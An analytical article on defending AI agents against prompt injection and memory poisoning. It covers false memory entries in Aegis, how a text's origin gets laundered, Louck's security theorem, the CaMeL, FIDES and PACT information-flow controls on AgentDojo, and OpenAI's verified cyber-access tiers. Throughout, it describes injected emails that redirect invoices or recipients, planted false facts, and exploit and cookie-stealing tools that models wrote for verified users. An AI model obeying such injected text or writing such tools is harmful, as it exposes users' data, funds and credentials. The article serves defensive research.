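Suppose an email tells an agent that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. If the agent obeys, it leaks one invoice, but if it also has memory, it may save the instruction as the user's preference and leak every later invoice too. All five systems that Yang and colleagues tested were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

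An operator can use a filter to block suspicious text before the system writes it to memory, or have the system rank suspicious entries lower or omit them when it retrieves text.

### Why a content filter misses false statements

*Utility Under Attack*, a preprint from August 2026, tests both defences in Aegis, an open-source memory system. Its author, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, works at Quantify Labs, which builds Aegis. This affiliation is less of a concern than usual because most of the results are unflattering to the product.

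The experiments use LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each question comes with about 50 past sessions, or roughly 250 exchanges between a user and an assistant. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory and retrieved 15 for each question. A language model then had to answer from those 15 or say it didn't know. It answered 86% of the 500 questions correctly, and 85% of a random sample of 120 that Karunanidhi used for the attacks.

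For each of those 120 questions, another language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer in the question's own words. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but in the false exchange the assistant said there were 15. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored text. They contained no instructions, and the model wrote them in a single pass without testing which wording worked best.

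Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A false statement ranked first for every question. False statements made up 20% of the retrieved text, or three of the 15 places, so all three reached the model every time.

Aegis checks text before storing it. The first three stages look for malformed input, passwords and other secrets, and known injection phrases. A language model then classifies anything from an untrusted source. All 360 false statements came from untrusted sources, and the filter refused none of them. By the rule of three, it probably refuses fewer than 1% of such statements.

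The same filter caught 83% of 250 indirect prompt injections and flagged 3.5% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, the test for over-defence. The preprint's abstract gives 1.5%, but that figure is for the first three stages alone, which caught 62% of the injections. The 83% overstates how well the filter recognises injections, because 155 of the roughly 208 it caught had already triggered the stage that looks for secrets by containing text shaped like a password or key.

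A filter can learn to recognise an injection by the command it contains. A false statement may differ from a true one only in being false, so the filter would already need the correct information to detect it. The filter could check new text for contradictions with the stored memory, but an honest update contradicts the memory too. For example, if the memory records 20 playlists and new text gives 15, the new text may be false, or the user may have deleted five.

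If true and false statements get the same scores, the likelihood ratio in the cost rule is 1 for every item. The decision then depends only on the source's base rate and the costs of the two errors. The best policy is to block either everything or nothing from a source, and moving the detector's threshold can't improve on that.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cleaning up memory after an attack. Deleting every entry from untrusted sources was the best of seven procedures, with a recovery score of 0.64. Content detectors from the security organisation OWASP scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. However, no automatic procedure could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source, because deleting the entry also deleted the true information.

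### Adding the source to the similarity score

Aegis's second defence works at retrieval. It ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms for usefulness, age and other origin data

The trust value depends on the channel the text arrived through. Text from untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool results, gets 0. The user's own messages, which Aegis labels "internal", get 0.7, and system text gets 1.

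Suppose a false statement from a web page competes with a true one from the user, and the smaller terms are equal. The false statement ranks higher if

w_s × similarity of the false statement > w_s × similarity of the true statement + 0.7 × w_t

Rearranging gives the lead in similarity that the false statement needs:

lead in similarity > 0.7 × w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so false statements needed a lead of 0.175 over the genuine evidence. They gained a lead of 0.32 by copying the question's wording. One sentence in the preprint states this inequality backwards, but a figure caption has it right. Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the required lead to 0.544.

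| What the memory contained | Weight on source | Accuracy | False statement ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Off | 85.0% | None present |
| False statements | Off | 30.0% | 100% |
| False statements | 0.15 | 31.7% | 87% |
| False statements | 0.35 | 47.5% | 2% |
| False statements and harmless, irrelevant untrusted text | Off | 31.7% | 100% |
| False statements and harmless, irrelevant untrusted text | 0.35 | 70.0% | 0% |
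| No attack, but the answers came from untrusted sources | Off | 85.8% | None present |
| No attack, but the answers came from untrusted sources | 0.35 | 4.2% | None present |

The shipped weight had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 80% of the time). It pushed some false statements out of first place, but they still filled three of the 15 places. The larger weight did help, and only 8.8% of the text retrieved with it was false.

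### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

In the first attack test, every untrusted memory was false, so the trust label alone was enough to identify the false ones. Karunanidhi therefore built a second memory in which about 19% of the stored text was harmless but labelled untrusted, and only about 6% of the untrusted text was false. The larger weight still raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%.

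That result is an upper bound, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer. By pushing that text out, Aegis also removed possible distractions for the model. Removing them may not explain the whole difference from the 47.5% in the first test, since the model scored 85% with all the distracting text in place and no attack.

The third memory contained no attack, but the exchanges with the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy was 85.8% with the source weight off. With the larger weight, Aegis retrieved none of the exchanges containing an answer, and the model got five of 120 questions right. It almost always replied that it didn't know.

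This is because the weights give an untrusted memory a score 0.245 lower than an equally similar one from the user, and similarity can add at most 0.45. If 15 of the user's memories have a similarity above about 0.46, even an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly can't reach the top 15. A store of 250 exchanges with one person can easily contain that many loosely related memories.

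The larger weight kept out genuine answers more effectively than it kept out attacks. In the first test, false statements still took 8.8% of the places, or about 1.3 of 15, while in the third test no genuine answers got through. The false statements probably did better because they copied the question's wording, which genuine answers rarely do.

Ranking stored text by its source also lets attackers make true information impossible to retrieve by getting it delivered through an untrusted channel. A developer could do the same by accident by giving a useful source a cautious label.

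We can use these figures to estimate when the larger weight is worth using. Suppose attackers choose questions without regard to where the answers come from, and the weight doesn't affect other questions. If attackers target every question, the larger weight raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 40% of the answers come from untrusted sources. If they target one question in ten, the limit falls to about 2%. These estimates treat a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as equally bad. An operator who minds wrong answers much more could accept a higher share of answers from untrusted sources.

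Tests on ordinary conversations can easily miss this drawback. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences with no attacks present. The dataset had no source labels, so a provenance check treated every message as the user's, blocked nothing, and therefore showed no drawback. Another defence had a language model judge each retrieved memory without seeing the question. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, affecting 15% of questions, and a blind audit found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled drops. Accuracy didn't change detectably, so an operator tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the drops.

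### Reserving places instead of lowering scores

Karunanidhi concludes that no source weight would work in this kind of formula. A weight large enough to cancel the attacker's gain would also hide honest untrusted text, because honest memories differ in similarity by about as much as the attacker can gain. This is plausible, but the experiments tried only two weights. A w_t of about 0.46 times w_s would just cancel a gain of 0.32, and nobody has measured how many honest answers that would exclude. The result may also depend on the model that calculates similarity.

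An attacker could gain more than 0.32 by testing different wordings. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks using feedback from trial runs, which raised their success by about 2% to 31%. Those attacks planted instructions rather than false facts, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a ranking defence tuned to one attack may fail against another.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted text can take in the list of retrieved results. Trusted text could then never push out all the untrusted text, and a well-worded attack couldn't fill the whole list. Nobody has built this for Aegis.

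The limit would have to be tight. In the first attack, the false statements took exactly three of the 15 places, and the model got only 30% of the questions right. A limit of three would have left them all in. A limit of one would leave a single false statement among 14 trusted memories, but it would hurt questions that need several pieces of untrusted evidence. The reserved place would also still go to the untrusted text with the highest similarity, so a false statement could displace a true one from the same tier. The limit would mainly protect answers that come from trusted sources.

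### Limiting how far a source can change a belief

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a company uses, and updates it with each new report. The weight of a report is the lower of two numbers, one for the source and one for how confident the text sounds, so confident wording can't raise a report's weight above its source's limit. The limit matters because a reliability estimate based on wording alone gave confidently worded false statements an average of 0.96 out of 1.

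With two possible values, a report of weight r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At a weight of 0.2, it multiplies them by 0.25. A false report from a low-trust source therefore makes its own claim less believable, and each repetition lowers the odds further. In Singh's simulations, 50 false reports never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted reports, but they always did when the memory kept the latest or most common value. The protection disappears once the source's limit rises above about 0.55.

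The same arithmetic can make an honest correction count as evidence against the truth. A true report with a weight of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the truth by about 0.43. When true corrections came from a source limited to that weight, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

These were simulations in which Singh assigned every source the right limit. When the false report passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's higher limit, the attack succeeded every time.

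### How stored text acquires a higher trust level

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that provenance laundering is a basic weakness of most memory defences, and describes three ways it can happen:

- **The agent's own summary.** A web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent puts this in its own words and saves it as a note. Weeks later, the note looks like something the agent worked out for itself.
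- **A trusted tool.** An attacker gets text into something that a trusted tool reads, and the tool returns it as part of its own output.
- **False corroboration.** An attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it seems to have independent support.

Summaries very often lose the source of the text unless developers prevent it. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small language models turn outside text into memories. On cases adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, between 96% and 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The prompt didn't ask the models to keep track of sources, so the test resembles a careless design more than a careful one.

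Summarising also made content filters unreliable. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a content filter reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 20%, but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. In another test, where the attacks were worded more indirectly, the filter made no difference.

Laundering can also happen without long-term memory. When a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines whether such summaries can make outside text look like the user's own request. It also cites work in which memory systems recorded permissions that nobody had given, even without an attacker.

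A laundered instruction can also spread. Yang and colleagues describe agents that retrieve a planted instruction, follow it and then save a record of what they did. The new record contains the instruction too, so deleting the original entry doesn't remove it from memory.

### What Louck's theorem states

Louck ranks trust labels from lowest to highest as untrusted, the agent's own notes, and trusted. A defence is "malleable" if an attacker can use any of the three laundering methods to raise an item's label without approval from a trusted source or the user. A system is secure if untrusted text can never cause a consequential action, such as a payment or a data transfer, without such approval.

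The most important assumption is that the system labels each item correctly when it first arrives, according to the channel and not the content. The attacker also can't forge labels, break cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions. Under these assumptions, the theorem has three parts:

1. Any defence that decides from an item's content, or from a record of its origins that depends on the content, is malleable and can be defeated.
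2. A system that doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing can be defeated.
3. A system is secure if it fixes the origin, passes the untrusted label on to everything derived from untrusted text, and allows an action based on that text only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

Each memory takes the lowest trust label of anything used to produce it, as in Biba's low-water-mark rule. A summary of a web page stays untrusted however harmless it sounds, and a tool's output is untrusted if the tool received untrusted input.

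Louck checked all three parts with a program that examined every possible state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. For the third part, this meant 3,270 states. Louck also checked that no single step can make a secure state insecure, and argued by hand that this holds for any number of slots and sessions.

In tests on eight language models, the defences failed largely as the theorem predicts.

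| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking of untrusted data within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. In Louck's design, the user must confirm actions that lack such support, which adds a step to honest requests based on outside information.

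### How far the theorem reaches

The first part shows that an attack can beat a content-based defence, but not that it usually does. In a smaller test, Louck varied the threshold of a content detector that scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. At the highest threshold, 56% of laundered attacks succeeded. Lowering it to 75 reduced this to 26% without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. Getting below 5% meant blocking two thirds of the legitimate actions. No threshold was perfect, but the reduction at 75 makes the detector worth having alongside other defences.

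It is also not entirely clear which real systems the first part covers. Karunanidhi accepts that it covers Aegis, but Aegis labels text by its channel, not its content. An attacker might be able to launder text through Aegis, depending on how it labels an agent's own summary of a web page, which the preprint doesn't specify. Louck gives *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) as an example of a content-based trust score, but that system records a trust level for the agent that wrote each memory. The 68% in the table comes from a simplified stand-in that approves an action if a supporting memory looks harmless or if two memories agree. A trusted agent could still write down something from a malicious page, so laundering might well work against the real system, but Louck's figure doesn't measure how often.

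The baseline that tracks data within one session is similarly limited. It fails because it treats everything in memory as clean. A version that kept its labels when saving text to memory could do much better.

The third part is nearly true by definition, because the rule for allowing an action is also the condition that defines security. Its practical value therefore depends on whether a real system can label sources correctly and keep those labels when it rewrites text. Louck tested this on Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, by keeping the labels in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Attacks succeeded in half of the runs without the defence and in none of the 96 runs with it.

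A compromised trusted source is a more serious problem. Louck tested attacks that used compromised trusted sources to confirm an untrusted value. One compromised source wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, while two independent ones let 67% of attacks through. But the system asks for confirmation only if the value came from untrusted text. Under the published decision rule, if a compromised tool supplies the malicious value itself, the system approves the action immediately. The SolarWinds attackers were in this position, since their code arrived in a genuine update from a trusted supplier.

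*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats all tool output as untrusted and trusts only what the user types or confirms. Its machine-checked proofs cover sessions of any length, but a careless user can still approve a malicious value.

Louck's design wouldn't have stopped the false playlist count, because it checks only consequential actions, and answering a question isn't one. Louck reports that false memories still influenced answers under every defence tested, so the operator also needs a way to decide which memories the agent reads. Karunanidhi's proposed limit on untrusted places might help, but it would need source labels that survive laundering, so the two designs would have to work together.

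## Limiting what untrusted text can cause in AI agents

Louck's design for agent memory restricts the actions that untrusted text can lead to, without judging whether the stored text is harmful. Other researchers apply the same principle to everything an agent reads. In their view, a source's trust level should determine which actions its text may trigger, not how sensitively a filter scans it. Biba's model and Perl's taint mode also work this way. An AI agent is harder to control, though, because it reads instructions and data together.

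Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to affect the body of the email, but it should not affect who receives it. A rule that prevents the page from changing the recipient works even if no filter would recognise an attack on the page.

### One request through CaMeL

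Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's task, such as sending the quarterly report to the address in Bob's latest email, between two language models and an ordinary program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes the design in detail.

1. The planning model reads the user's request and none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch Bob's latest email, extract an address from it, fetch the report, and send the report to that address.
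2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email and records where it came from.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of its sources, which include the email. Each value also has a list of the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the report, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool call and the records of its arguments and then allows or denies the call.

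If the email contains a hidden command to forward all the user's invoices, the command has no effect, because the planning model never receives it and the program has no step for forwarding invoices.

A hidden line that gives the attacker's address as Bob's is more dangerous. The second model may return that address, and the unchanged program would then send the report to the attacker. Separating the two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023, doesn't prevent this, but the check in step 5 does if the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

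The same policy blocks the call even if the address really is Bob's, because it depends only on where the address came from. The user could then approve the call, or the operator could write a policy that also uses the list of people allowed to read the report. If Bob is on that list, sending him the report reveals nothing new, and the attacker's address won't be on it.

CaMeL checks its policies only when a tool call is about to happen, so an agent may do a lot of work before a call fails. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs. It tests every path through the program against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the extension returns that path so the planning model can repair the program. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it may reject some safe programs.

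CaMeL's protection also depends on its code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a similar agent built on a formally verified interpreter, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. Anything the agent produces from several inputs is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

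FIDES checks these labels against two basic rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent decided on it without having read untrusted text. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. In the tests below, a payment had to satisfy the first rule, and an email had to satisfy at least one of the two.

The agent's conversation also has a label, and a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it works step by step and can open the variable to read the text. Doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks payments and similar actions.

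An operator can relax this for very short answers. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if it is rated above 4. The second model reads the reviews and returns only "true" or "false". That is too short to contain an instruction, so the planning model can read it and still make the booking. Someone who plants a fake review might change the answer, but the user had already accepted both outcomes.

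### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) combines 97 user tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack, with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. Costa and colleagues used 36 such goals and paired each user task with every goal from the same setting.

With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, and a simpler defence that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need reduced it to 20. When FIDES also enforced its rules, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, all in the Slack tasks, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was a real injection.

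The guarantee is that untrusted text can't trigger a forbidden action if the labels and rules are right. In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The zero therefore shows that the rules work with correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would get the labels right.

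The next table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Office (40 tasks) | Travel (20) | Banking (16) | Slack (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent with rules enforced | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with rules enforced | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Over all 97 tasks, FIDES completed about 62% and the undefended agent about 81%. With GPT-4o the difference was larger, 52% against 82%, because that model often misused the variables. CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss, from 84% of tasks completed by an undefended agent to 77% with CaMeL.

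### Checking where each argument came from

Several systems from 2026 focus on the arguments of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and body. PACT, by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument one of six roles, including "target" for recipients and web addresses, "command" for code and "content" for text such as a summary. Like FIDES, PACT gives each value the trust level of its least trusted source. Before each call, it checks whether that level is high enough for the argument's role. A web page can therefore supply the body of an email but not the recipient.

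Fan and colleagues tested PACT on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 27 attack goals, and ran their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL for comparison. These are the results for the three models they call the strongest:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attack goals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46–60% | 24–26 of 27 |
| FIDES | 49–56% | 24–26 of 27 |
| CaMeL | 29–31% | 27 of 27 |
| PACT | 38–46% | 27 of 27 |

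PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL with each model, but the security results are weak evidence. The undefended agents already stopped nearly every attack, so the defences could stop at most three more attack goals. By the rule of three, stopping all 27 shows only that the success rate of similar attacks is probably below about 11%.

The comparison may also have used inaccurate versions of the rival systems. In it, FIDES was no better at stopping attacks than having no defence, whereas its developers, Costa and colleagues, reported no successful attacks when its rules were enforced. Fan and colleagues also describe FIDES as judging a whole tool call at once, but Costa and colleagues explain how it can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

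PACT's more useful contribution may be assigning roles automatically. On 20 real tools, it identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and its origin 77.4% of the time. When uncertain, it defaults to the less trusted origin, so many of these errors should block harmless calls instead of letting attacks through. PACT also needs to track origins across several steps. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% without this tracking, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool and lose its label.

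*ToolFence* (2026) uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply each sensitive argument, and rechecks the values on every call. The request to use the address in Bob's email could then authorise that email to supply the recipient's address, for this task only. This would fix the false alarm in the CaMeL example, but someone who had taken over Bob's mailbox would get the report.

*ARGUS* (2026) considers tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads while working. It allows a state-changing action only if a complete chain of harmless causes supports it. *PACE* (2026) decides whether to allow a tool call at the last point before the call takes effect, and warns that later steps can undo a check. If a system restores a blocked call or rewrites an approved one, it has to check the final version again.

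### Origin labels inside the model

All these systems control an agent from outside the model. *Origin Is All You Need* instead changes the model so that it processes text differently depending on its source. The application gives every token a ring number: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's messages and 3 for outside text.

In an ordinary language model, an attention score determines how much the model draws on token j when it processes token i. The score depends only on the tokens' internal representations, h_i and h_j, each a list of d numbers. The modified model adds a term b for the two tokens' rings, r_i and r_j:

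attention score = (h_i · h_j) / √d + b(r_i, r_j)

Training makes this term strongly negative when the model's own output draws on outside text, and leaves it near zero for the user's messages. The model also adds a learned marker of each token's ring to that token's representation, and a learned scaling factor keeps the marker from getting lost in later processing. Developers can add these to an existing model in two rounds of training, first teaching it what the rings mean and then teaching it to resist injections.

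The paper reports that attack success rates were near zero on four collections of indirect injections, and that the model also withstood attacks from someone with full access to its weights. The model learned this behaviour from examples, so these test results are not a guarantee like the one FIDES provides. The ring numbers could also let untrusted instructions gain a more trusted label. If the model summarises a malicious web page, its summary is in ring 1, even though the instructions in it came from ring 3.

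### When a document contains the instructions

Restrictions cause the most trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Several AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES then blocks the agent from scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks as ones where the agent has to see some data before it can choose its next step.

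AgentDojo may understate the problem. The AgentDyn benchmark is harder for systems that plan in advance, and *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as having longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. According to *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), the AgentDyn paper found that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's open-ended tasks.

Planning ahead is also hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such agents wrote plans averaging 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo.

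### Approvals and policies

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the agent can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier studies overstated how much restrictions limit agents, because they compared a restricted agent that gets no approvals with an undefended one that acts freely. Many real agents already ask before any consequential action. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before such actions could complete 24% of AgentDojo tasks without an approval, while FIDES could complete 50%.

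PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own agent, adds knowledge of the rules to FIDES so that the planning model can avoid steps that would need approval. It completed 59% of tasks without any approvals. With the o4-mini model and unlimited approvals, FIDES needed about one approval for every two tasks it completed, and PRUDENTIA needed about one for every four. Their completion rates were similar.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a document once instead of approving every action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user gives one approval instead of ten. However, endorsing the email makes all of its text trusted, including any item an attacker has hidden in the list.

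These figures assume that users approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see frequent requests may start approving them without reading them. People are more likely to do this when attacks are rare, as with Axelsson's intrusion alarms.

Someone also has to write the rules and label the data. Costa and colleagues used only three general policies but still had to assign one to each of 27 tools, and a company would have to do the same for each tool it added. PACT drafts its rules automatically, but it makes the errors described above.

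Sequeira and colleagues' system, Agent-Sentry, learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs instead of using handwritten policies. A classifier compares the order of tool calls and the sources of their arguments with those runs. If the result is unclear, the system checks an allowlist of known argument values from trusted sources, and a language model judges any remaining cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. However, it relies partly on the agent to report where each value came from, and a hijacked agent could report the wrong source.

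### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker can do harm without causing any action that the rules forbid. In another of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a coworker on Slack. One email contains an instruction for the second model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends an empty message to the right person, which breaks no rule. The rules would also allow a false summary, or the false playlist count in the memory experiments.

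One of AgentDojo's attacks makes a travel assistant call a particular destination gorgeous and well worth a visit. This involves no forbidden action, so FIDES doesn't block it. But FIDES keeps the untrusted label on the text, so an application could show the user that the recommendation came from an outside source. Sequeira and colleagues likewise leave out attacks that affect only the agent's answer, such as adding a link to a phishing site.

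Fan and colleagues list two more gaps. Harmful text can appear in an argument that may contain outside content, such as malware instructions in the body of an email. An attacker might also get the agent to call a dangerous tool with arguments that all come from trusted sources. CaMeL and FIDES are better protected against the second problem because they also control how the agent chooses its tools, but they still rely on the user and the tools being trustworthy.

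Stricter rules could stop some of these attacks. For instance, an operator could forbid the agent to send any untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't email a summary of a web page. Screening the text for false or harmful content is less reliable, but the agent can still email summaries of text that passes.

### Combining restrictions with a detector

Kolluri and colleagues leave detectors out of their comparison because detectors offer no guarantee. In one study they cite, every attack attempt got past a combination of two defences trained into the model. Fan and colleagues think content filters complement PACT, since each covers attacks that the other doesn't. I find their view convincing, as long as a clean result from the detector never removes a restriction.

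Costa and colleagues mention a design that breaks this condition by relabeling a document from untrusted to trusted if an injection classifier finds nothing. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee. Suppose 1,000 documents contain injections and the classifier misses 286, the rate Meta reported for Prompt Guard on unfamiliar indirect injections. All 286 could then trigger payments. If they had kept their untrusted labels, they could at worst distort summaries and answers.

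Restrictions also change the best threshold for the detector. In the two-source example from the first section, a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the untrusted source's threshold was 0.99. If restrictions limit the harm of a miss to that of five false alarms, the threshold rises to 2.49. The detector then flags 0.6% of honest outsiders' items instead of 16%, but its miss rate rises from 16% to 69%. The trusted source's threshold stays at 3.30 because its text can still trigger payments, so most of the difference between the two thresholds disappears.

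That calculation assumes the restrictions always work. If wrong labels let one missed attack in 20 do its full harm, the average harm of a miss roughly doubles, and the untrusted source's threshold should be about 2.16.

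## Verified users: fewer refusals for approved security work

Systems that restrict what an agent may do with untrusted text usually assume the user is honest. A company that sells access to an AI model can't assume this when a user asks for help breaking into a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore check the identity of people who do security work, and their models refuse fewer requests from people the companies approve.

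### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Many companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so the company can fix them before a criminal finds them. The testers need much the same help from an AI model as a criminal does. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send that request to fix the code, but so might someone who has copied another company's code and wants to break into its systems.

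The problem is worst just after a flaw becomes public. A company that has installed the fix may want a short program that exploits the flaw, to confirm that the attack no longer works. An attacker wants the same program to use against companies that haven't installed the fix yet. If both send the same request, no threshold can separate them, so a provider that knows nothing about its users has to help both or refuse both.

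Suppose 1,000 people ask for such a program and 20 of them are attackers. Helping everyone equips 20 attackers, while refusing everyone turns away 980 people doing their jobs. Now suppose 880 of the honest users and one of the attackers pass an identity check. If the provider helps only those who pass, it turns away 100 honest people and helps one attacker.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers screened for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. People could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team.

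When a classifier flagged a harmless request, the user still got an answer, but from a weaker model. This does less harm than a refusal, so the cost rule allows a lower threshold. OpenAI hoped very few people would need to join the programme and planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests.

In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and available only to users in the highest of several new tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. At the time, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

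OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how answers differed by tier. The first request was for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit. The second request was to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even for the verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it on a local copy.

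The published wording of the second request does not show that the user had permission to attack that website. The model's willingness to help depended on the account's approval.

### What Blue and Red changed

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity programme, in May. On 10 August it added two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced testing, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports.

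The two tiers loosen different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the filter outside the model that screens requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared the two on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

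| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because the model itself still refused. OpenAI intends Blue for less dangerous work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works, but it gave no comparable figures for that work. A security team can't tell from this test how many of its everyday refusals Blue would prevent.

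The table also shows that the check on content became much weaker in the higher tier. In one published example, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets round the Mac's password store and reads a browser's login cookies. An authorised tester may well need such a tool, but a thief would want it too. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with or without Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would continue to block for verified users.

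### The tiers at the end of November 2026

By the end of November, OpenAI's help page listed these combinations:

| Model | Daybreak off | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
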